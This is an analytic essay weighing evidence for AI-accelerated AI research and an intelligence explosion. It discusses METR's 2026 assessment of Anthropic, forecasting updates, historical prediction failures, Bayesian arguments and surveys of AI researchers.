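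To find out whether progress has sped up, researchers need a measure that works across several years of models. A single benchmark won't do, because early models score close to zero on a hard test and later ones score close to 100 on an easy test. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using item response theory, a statistical method for comparing people who took different exams. A common form of it is

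expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' results connect the tests they did take.

Anthropic has an internal version of Epoch's index, which METR calls AECI. According to an unofficial guide, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Relatively few results connect these to Epoch's public data, so the two indexes' scores aren't directly comparable. To look for acceleration, analysts fit two straight lines to the scores over time, one before a chosen date and one after, and divide the second slope by the first. If a company's models improved by 14 points a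 year and then by 28, the ratio would be 2.

Anthropic calculated that its models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year before Claude Mythos Preview, which was 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months early. Claude Opus 4.7, released afterwards, was only one point above the earlier trend. A sceptic could reasonably say that Anthropic had built one unusually good model and that the trend was otherwise unchanged.

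A total's growth can also speed up when the growth of its parts does not. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic made up more of it. A chart of the best models from all companies could bend upwards in the same way when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

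### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic let METR look at its internal records. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, studying data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. The team also held about fifteen interviews. It had the scores of unreleased models but did not ask to try them.

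METR compared the growth of AECI scores since October 2025 with growth over the earlier period, which began in March 2024.

| Estimate | Growth as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be a surprise |

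The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 makes the main result look firmer than it is, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Changing other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Lewis's objection that no scale of AI capability has equal steps has a practical effect here. An estimate of 1.1 would leave almost nothing to explain, though every figure in the table is above one.

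The 1.4 figure is hard to interpret. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR also warns that Anthropic's models improved relatively slowly for a period before late 2025, and that they are now close to the maximum score on more of its benchmarks.

The company's unreleased models are the best reason to think that the pace has changed. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and has long warned of its dangers, accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone who looked only at public models could make a valid case for a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change. He argues that this case fails once the later internal models are included. Naam's reading was therefore a fair one of the public record, which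 did not include those models.

Some public evidence now also suggests a speed-up. The time horizons that METR published later in November were doubling about twice as fast as they had between 2019 and 2025, and the loss figures for OpenAI's models had been falling much faster since early 2026. These measures don't depend on Anthropic's records, but they don't show what caused the speed-up.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

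METR measured the growth in scores, but its view of the cause is a judgement. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, and thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part when the pace first picked up in late 2025.

In the interviews, Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up was due to AI. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas with AI's help. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

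Comparing one period with another can't separate these causes, since Anthropic hired people and improved its models at the same time. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly choosing when developers could use AI. Anthropic could do something similar with its research teams, though taking AI away from half of them would be expensive, and the researchers might resist, as METR's developers did.

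*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. Researchers had seen "signs of life" suggesting that this might come soon. METR therefore found mostly that a large workforce of people was getting more done, which is weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion than automated researchers would be.

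### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose the removals. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said many of its conclusions matched his own.

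METR published a table of the kinds of evidence it saw but couldn't describe, including important intermediate measures, forecasts, details of possible bottlenecks and estimates of algorithmic progress. The last of these would be especially valuable, because the rate at which AI software becomes more efficient was the biggest source of uncertainty in Tadepalli's estimate. Anthropic presumably knows more about that rate than any outsider, but hasn't shared what it knows.

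Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the central finding significant partly because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That directly challenges the argument that compute or slow experiments will hold research back. But an economist who doubts METR's finding can't check its measurements for errors.

METR says readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal." There are reasons to trust it. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, and it kept control of its conclusions. It also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. But METR admits that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions, so it is under some pressure not to.

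The assessment also showed that Anthropic's public statements had been less informative than its private ones. Brinsa reports that in August the company told the public that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two but conceded that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

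### From a doubled pace to a date

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that doubling overall progress is much more impressive than it sounds. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted report.

AI progress comes partly from better software and partly from more training compute. If each used to contribute half and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double overall progress, since the average of 3 and 1 is 2. Software research itself needs both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling its pace with labour alone takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty at each step and gets a range of four to nine. She then raises the figure to perhaps ten, equivalent to each researcher doing ten days' work in a day, because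 faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster.

She notes that this fits the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. The match is less reassuring than it looks, because the result depends heavily on the starting figures. If the overall speed-up is 2 and AI accounts for 80 per cent of it, the same arithmetic requires about six times the labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Starting from the figure of 1.4 for all developers, it requires less than three times the labour.

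Cotra's most dramatic conclusion, that simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, depends on the acceleration compounding. METR's analysis of the AECI scores can't establish that it does, because the second of its two lines is straight. The method can detect a change to a faster pace, but not the continually rising pace that an explosion requires. Cotra's argument for expecting further acceleration is that if ideas are getting harder to find and compute isn't growing any faster, merely holding the new pace takes more and more help from AI. A few more months of growth at double the old rate would make that argument considerably stronger.

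### The forecast of November 2026

On 10 November the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. By this they meant AI good enough that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. In August Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines of the group, had given even odds of reaching that stage before 2029. The group also put the chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

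METR's assessment was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, a figure they presumably got by raising 2 to the power 0.8. They said this was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario and admitted that their own model had not predicted it. Even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 per cent.

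To their credit, Lifland and colleagues admit that the reported result was very unlikely under their model. Either the model or the report may be wrong. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3, in which case AI's contribution would be only about 1.2. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in their model but reached no firm conclusion.

Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In those, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. But these futures were unusual among the model's simulations. In the median one, AI already had the research taste of a typical human researcher by September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with how badly the latest AI models did at judging research proposals. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the predicted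 progress was slower.

The simpler methods used by Lifland and colleagues gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these methods extrapolated from Anthropic's own figures, including its staff's reports of their productivity and a chart of how much research it has automated, so agreement among the methods is not much of an independent check. Lifland and colleagues said that they had published quickly because the subject was urgent and that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusions.

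Mowshowitz was surprised mainly that other people were surprised. He said that people inside the companies had already been warning that they had private information pointing to short timelines, and he asked why anyone had expected the evidence to look different. He has a point about forecasters such as Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But outsiders had good reason to wait, because they couldn't see what the insiders had seen, staff had a poor record of judging their own gains, and Anthropic's public estimate in August was lower than its private one. Mowshowitz also wants Congress to see the full report, which would at least let more people check it.

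### Anthropic's threshold and its share sale

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thought the company had already met it.

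In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had based its judgment that it met the threshold on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models." Advocates who cite the filing as confirmation that AI has already doubled the pace are claiming more than the company did. The difference from METR's finding may also be partly due to the baselines. METR compared the past year with an average that included a slow period, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate, which is harder to double.

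A sceptic can also point to the timing. Chan and Huamani note that the assessment came out as Anthropic prepared to sell shares later that month, in what could be the largest such offering ever. A company whose product helps to build its own successor sounds like a good investment, and Anthropic decided which evidence the public could see. That is a good reason to want the redacted data, but not to assume that the true figure is lower, because Anthropic had told the public less in August than it told METR, and its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down.

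## Past failures, forecasting records and expert opinion

Hardly anyone outside Anthropic can check its records, and few people can judge an economist's model of research. Most have to judge the advocates by how earlier predictions about AI turned out, how surprising the new ones are and what well-informed people think of them. Sceptics often start by arguing that an intelligence explosion would be unlike anything in history, so the claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that people have been saying since the 1950s that human-level AI is close.

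### Seventy years of missed dates

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. In 1965 he expected that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating AI within a generation.

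Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined whether such errors were typical in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, using a database of 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The dates were often fifty years apart. About a third of the predictions they classed as expert put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made, and 15 older predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. The data did not support the popular joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

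Armstrong and Sotala had a good explanation for the poor record. Experts do well at tasks where they quickly find out whether they were right, but someone who forecasts the arrival of AI may wait decades to find out. It is also much easier to predict how long hard work will take than when somebody will have a new idea.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, came from a spreadsheet error. Katja Grace pointed out in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* that the two had misread a column recording how people arrived at their predictions as a record of who was an expert. Kurzweil and Good, among others, were in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's field.

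| Forecaster | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The data are very sparse, but the groups' forecasts now appear to differ. People who worked on AGI expected it soonest, perhaps because they knew more or because people who think AGI is far away work on something else.

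The famous failures are a biased sample too, because bold predictions get published and remembered. When the British researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, most did not expect human-level AI by 2014, so the field as a whole was more cautious than Simon and Minsky. AI Impacts similarly argues that the wide spread of predictions proves that many individuals were wrong, but not that the whole set of dates is uninformative.

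Advocates usually reply that a missed date does not mean the event will never happen. The chess champion Simon predicted arrived in 1997, thirty years late. The theorem he predicted arrived in 1996 on a generous reading, when an automated prover settled an old problem in algebra, and in 2026 on a stricter one. This reply fully answers the claim that past failures show AGI is impossible, but it helps much less with dates, since anyone who had planned around Simon's ten-year forecast would have waited for most of a career. A missed date also counts against the method that produced it. Simon and Minsky seem to have extrapolated from the early successes of their own programs. METR's time horizons are a far better measure of progress than anything they had, but a forecaster who extends the trend still assumes that recent success will continue.

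### How much evidence an extraordinary claim needs

Thorstad put the burden of proof on advocates because their claims are extraordinary, and Williams treats this as a question of what to expect before looking at the specific evidence. When Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, raised the principle that extraordinary claims need more evidence, Kokotajlo said that people overuse it. He accepts it for claims with a very low prior probability, but thinks people are often wrong about which claims those are. He says they call a claim extraordinary because they disagree with it, without working through the reasons for it.

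His example is economists who say that output can't grow by more than 10 per cent a year because it never has. Growth was much slower in earlier centuries, so an economist who reasoned this way two hundred years ago would have ruled out modern growth rates. Collier answers that at almost any moment in history, people would have been right to predict that they would not live through an industrial revolution. Both are right because the first argument extrapolates from the growth rate, which has risen over the centuries, and Collier's from the number of generations that saw no industrial revolution.

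The same difficulty affects the record of AI itself. Laplace's rule of succession, which Yudkowsky used against Chollet, can turn a run of failures into a forecast. If the count starts with the Dartmouth conference of 1956, where the field got its name, there have been 70 years without AGI, and the rule gives a 12 per cent chance that AGI will arrive in the next ten years. If the count starts in 2012, when deep learning took off, there have been 14 years without AGI, and the chance is 40 per cent. Neither figure uses any information about what AI can do now. They differ only because of the choice of starting year, and the rule provides no way to make that choice.

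A low prior can also be overcome. Bayes' theorem says that

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose someone gives an intelligence explosion a 1 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 99. They then see something ten times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. The odds become 10 to 99, or about 9 per cent. A second, independent observation of the same strength makes them 100 to 99, or just over 50 per cent. Someone who started at one in a million would need six such observations to reach even odds.

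So a few ordinary pieces of evidence may add up to "extraordinary evidence", as long as they are independent. If the second observation only repeats the first in another form, the probability stays at 9 per cent. A sceptic can reasonably say that new benchmark records are mostly the same observation repeated.

### Sumpter and Häggström

A calculation like this requires estimates of how likely the evidence is if the claim is true and how likely it is if the claim is false. David Sumpter (2013), an applied mathematician at Uppsala University, argued in *Why "intelligence explosion" and many other futurist arguments are nonsense* that nobody could make those estimates in this case. He wrote the post at the invitation of Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who had been taking the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously on his own blog.

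Sumpter found nothing logically wrong with the arguments for an intelligence explosion, but thought the available data couldn't support them. He called such theories "nonsense". To illustrate, he imagined someone in Mesopotamia 5,000 years ago who sees a chariot roll past and foresees flying machines that drop bombs on cities. The neighbours call this nonsense and suggest building a four-wheeled wagon for the harvest. Sumpter argued that they are right, even though the prophecy eventually comes true, because a passing chariot is no evidence about flying machines.

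Häggström replied the next day in *No nonsense* (2013). He said he was agnostic about an intelligence explosion and wanted only to show that Sumpter's argument failed. He pointed out that climate scientists make predictions about the distant future that nobody can test yet, but derive them from testable science such as the greenhouse effect. He thought the study of an intelligence explosion could work the same way, though it was incomparably less developed.

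Häggström also objected to the inference from "much harder" to "much less likely". He had started the Gothenburg half-marathon 16 times and finished every time. Running the whole race is many times harder than running the first 500 metres, yet he put his chances of finishing at about 97 per cent, compared with about 99.5 per cent for reaching 500 metres. Sumpter replied in the comments that this example worked because there was plenty of data on Häggström and on other runners. He said he had not meant that an intelligence explosion was unlikely, only that nobody had the data to say either way.

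Another problem with the chariot story is that the wagon and the flying machine don't exclude each other, and both were built. The wagon was more probable, which is a good reason for a farmer to work on it first, but not a reason to dismiss the flying machine.

The two men never settled what would count as data. Häggström cited Moore's law and the fact that nature has produced intelligence at least once, and admitted that neither implied an explosion. Sumpter suggested comparing the amount of careful discussion of data in *On the Origin of Species* with the amount in any paper on an intelligence explosion. This was a fair criticism of what people had written by 2013. Yudkowsky's paper on returns to cognitive reinvestment, which Häggström recommended most highly, mainly explained what somebody ought to measure. Researchers have since begun to measure it. Tadepalli's estimate, for example,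 has wide intervals, but it is a model that people can check against data and revise.

Sumpter's own evidence looks weak in hindsight. He advised readers to talk to researchers at a machine-learning conference, where he said they would find a field in crisis over its lack of progress. He wrote this a year after deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition.

One commenter on Häggström's reply thought the real disagreement was about when to theorise. The commenter argued that scientists have good reason to distrust grand theories that go beyond the data, because in most fields nothing is lost by waiting, but that waiting could do great harm if the first superhuman AI might be impossible to control. Häggström agreed. The argument is a good reason to study even an unlikely danger, but it isn't evidence that the danger is likely.

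### The 2022 tournament

Since 2013, forecasters have also built up a record that people can score. In 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, making forecasts about threats to humanity and about nearer-term events, including progress in AI. Some were experts in the relevant fields and others were "superforecasters" who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the results for the first 38 questions.

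The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened on the four AI benchmarks.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

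Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. By the summer of 2026 several AI systems had achieved a perfect score at the Olympiad, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). The four outcomes would favour the experts' view over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but the true figure is much smaller because language models improved at everything together.

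Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology. For example, the superforecasters' median guess for how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 32 times too high. Someone who expects every new technology to disappoint would have done well on carbon capture and badly on AI, which is another example of the reference-class problem. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly.

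Advocates can fairly use the tournament against anyone who cites superforecasters as authorities on AI timelines. It is weaker evidence about who is right in the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute compared people's short-term accuracy with their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 and found essentially no correlation. One of the tournament's unresolved questions is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1 per cent and the experts put it at 9 per cent.

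### Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of how AI might develop. When *AI 2027* came out, one of his co-authors, Scott Alexander, used the earlier story to recommend the new one. "He got it all right," Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, before listing some exceptions.

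A more careful assessment, *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025), found 35 predictions in the story for the years 2022 to 2024. It rated 19 as fully correct, nine as partly correct or ambiguous and seven as wrong. Seven of the nine predictions for 2022 were fully correct, but only seven of the 16 for 2024 were. The grader spent about an hour on the assessment, relied mostly on intuition and consulted Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo, so the exact numbers don't mean much. Still, getting over half fully right is impressive for a story that Kokotajlo never presented as a list of firm predictions.

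He foresaw that companies would turn text predictors into chatbots, have them write notes to themselves before answering, and then combine them into agents. He also expected revenue to cover training costs by 2023. He wrongly predicted that the chip shortage would ease in 2024 and that a flood of AI propaganda would split the internet into separate political camps. In general he did better on technology than on society, and if anything he underestimated what AI would be able to do.

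Collier, who finds parts of *AI 2027* implausible, asked him how much she should trust him because of this record. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," he said. *AI 2027* forecasts fewer years ahead, but its accuracy depends on more technological changes, including the intelligence explosion. He agreed that each added speculation makes a story less likely.

Kokotajlo had meant to continue the 2021 story up to AGI and beyond, but he lost his nerve and published only the part up to 2026. So the successful record contains no forecast of an explosion. This matters because "no explosion" covers two different futures, one in which AI improves slowly and one in which it improves fast but without a feedback loop in research. To extend the Bayes example, suppose that someone began with the probabilities in the first column below, and that the progress of the past five years was ten times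 as likely in a future with fast improvement, with or without an explosion, as in one with slow improvement.

| Future | Before | Chance of seeing this progress | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 90% | 5% | 47% |
| Fast progress, no explosion | 9% | 50% | 47% |
| Fast progress and an explosion | 1% | 50% | 5% |

The probability of an explosion rises fivefold, so being right about capability does support the claim. But an explosion is still only a ninth as likely as fast progress without one, as it was at the start, so more evidence of this sort can never raise the probability of an explosion above 10 per cent. Only an observation that is more likely if an explosion is coming than if progress is merely fast could do that, such as clear evidence that AI is speeding up AI research by a growing amount.

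An advocate could answer that the record is evidence about Kokotajlo's judgment as well as about AI. He reasoned correctly about several steps in a row, and someone who can do that may also be right about the next ones. This is reasonable up to a point, but people remember his scenario because it came true, and nobody has collected the other scenarios from 2021. Kokotajlo says that Dario Amodei and a few others at OpenAI and Anthropic expected AGI by now, though he thinks far more people underestimated the pace of progress. His own next scenario has also been less accurate. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) showed that events in the scenario's first year moved more slowly than it had predicted.

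### Etzioni's poll

Sceptics have also appealed to the opinion of AI researchers. In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He was answering Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which had used surveys of AI researchers. Etzioni had run his own poll of fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Fellowship is an honour for researchers with long records in the field.

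AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) reports that the poll quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked 193 fellows when "we" would achieve it. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next ten years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years and 25 per cent chose never. Etzioni called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and so counted 92.5 per cent of the respondents as agreeing with him.

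Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist well known for his warnings about AI, had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll and was surprised to find himself listed among the unworried. Dafoe and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the poll had not asked about threats. Bostrom's survey, which he ran with Vincent Müller and published as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, had asked about them. More than half of the highly cited researchers who answered it saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity. Bostrom had also never claimed that superintelligence was imminent. His survey had asked researchers for dates, and he thought their median dates were, if anything, too early.

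Etzioni argued that his survey results refuted Bostrom's, but Dafoe and Russell replied that the two sets agreed. They noted that over half of Bostrom's respondents had given a date more than 25 years away for a 50% chance of human-level AI, so most people would naturally expect superintelligence even later. They accepted Etzioni's numbers but denied that a danger 25 years away should be ignored, arguing that nobody reasons that way about the climate.

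Their reply doesn't address the narrower claim that most of these experts thought superintelligence was a long way off. The fellows were also right that it wouldn't arrive in the first ten years, which ended in March 2026. But the poll allowed each person only one answer, so a fellow who saw a 40 per cent chance within 25 years would probably have ticked "more than 25 years", as would one who saw no chance in that time. Dafoe and Russell overstate the opposite case when they suggest that Etzioni could have reported that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable, since fellows could choose a date without being certain it would happen.

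Etzioni replied on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that all three of them wanted to judge the risk by data and thought the press had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He wrote that "time will tell" about their remaining differences. He did not respond to the complaint that his poll had asked the wrong question, or to the argument that its results matched Bostrom's.

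### Whether there will be a warning

Dafoe and Russell had also mentioned Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within a day. Yudkowsky based an argument on such cases in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Wilbur Wright thought in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent sure in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he supervised one. Yudkowsky argued that if people can think something is decades away when they are about to do it, AI researchers' feeling that AGI is distant is little evidence that it is. He said they judge by how hard the work is with today's tools, although whoever builds AGI will use later ones.

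The title of Yudkowsky's essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" refers to an experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Three-quarters of those who were alone reacted, but only a tenth did when two actors beside them ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works mainly by letting everybody know that it is socially acceptable to leave. He expected no such signal for AGI before it was too late.

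Advocates hand-pick Wright and Fermi, just as sceptics hand-pick Simon and Minsky. The four examples show that even the best experts can be badly wrong in either direction. That is a good reply to someone who says AGI must be far away because researchers think so, but it is not evidence that AGI is close.

Etzioni later proposed the kind of warning signs that Yudkowsky thought would be missing. *New article from Oren Etzioni* includes among them fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, systems that formulate their own learning problems, and success at limited versions of the Turing test such as Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Language models have since mastered these puzzles, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities. Few people treated either as an alarm, which is roughly what Yudkowsky predicted. But many AI researchers changed their minds around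 the time ChatGPT came out.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The evidence for that change comes from surveys by AI Impacts, which put largely the same questions to AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the third survey, of 2,778 people who had recently published at leading conferences or in a leading journal. They asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The date by which researchers gave it a 50% chance moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then to 2047 in 2023.

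Each survey also asked about an intelligence explosion. One question presented the argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Respondents said how likely this was to be broadly correct. Others estimated what would follow high-level machine intelligence. These are the median answers.

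| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Explosive progress two years later | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive progress 30 years later | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than people two years later | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than people 30 years later | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The typical researcher therefore took an explosion seriously without expecting a quick one. This counts against both sceptics who say that the field regards the idea as science fiction and advocates who treat it as common knowledge among experts. The wording makes the first row look stronger than it is. The argument is that the loop "could" speed up progress, so someone who thought an explosion possible but unlikely might still agree with it. The question also covers progress that became ten times faster and then levelled off, which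 is not an explosion in the sense of progress that keeps accelerating.

These answers hardly changed while the expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved by 13 years. Perhaps respondents gave the questions little thought. About 300 researchers answered each one in 2023, and the median answer to the first was the middle option. But the three-way Bayes example also gives a reason to expect this stability, because ChatGPT was good evidence that AI was improving fast and much weaker evidence about what happens once AI does the research.

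Grace and colleagues also asked researchers what would have slowed AI most over the previous decade. The researchers thought a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have had the largest effect, and halving researchers' effort one of the smallest. If compute matters more than research effort, adding a vast number of automated researchers might achieve less than advocates hope. The differences between the answers were modest, though, and Grace and colleagues suspect that some people misunderstood the question.

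The surveys' results depend heavily on how the question is phrased. Of the respondents asked about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task, half gave the year by which it would reach a given probability, and half gave the probability for a given year. The first group's even-odds date was 17 years away and the second's was 34, and the combined date was 2047. Other respondents said when machines would be able to do every occupation, and their even-odds date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are almost seventy years apart. The 2016 and 2022 surveys found a similar gap. Advocates and sceptics can therefore accurately cite very different dates from the same survey.

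There is also no obvious group of researchers to trust more than the rest. In the first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), seniority and citation counts did not predict researchers' forecasts, but where they came from did. Researchers from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, and those from North America expected it in 74.

Some of the shorter-range forecasts can now be checked. In 2023 researchers put even odds on AI solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem within 27 years, or by around 2050, but it took only three years. Grace and colleagues had warned that the respondents were experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that only 15 per cent of those invited took part. But like the tournament's forecasts, this one underestimated the speed of progress, and its error was much larger than the differences between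 most rival timelines.

### Newer panels

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which puts new questions each month to AI scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters. The panel has also underestimated how fast AI capabilities would advance. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), published that November, it gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, but this happened within a year.

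In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute designed one survey round around the idea that AI could speed up its own development. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected the best model to solve 33 per cent of a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 did so soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had between them already solved three of those, so the jump was less dramatic than it sounds. Even so, GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

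The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the most recent AGI forecasts, from April and May 2026. Experts and superforecasters estimated when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. To qualify, an AI must outperform 90 per cent of professionals on nearly all the work in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters, who used to give later dates than the experts, gave a median date of 2047.

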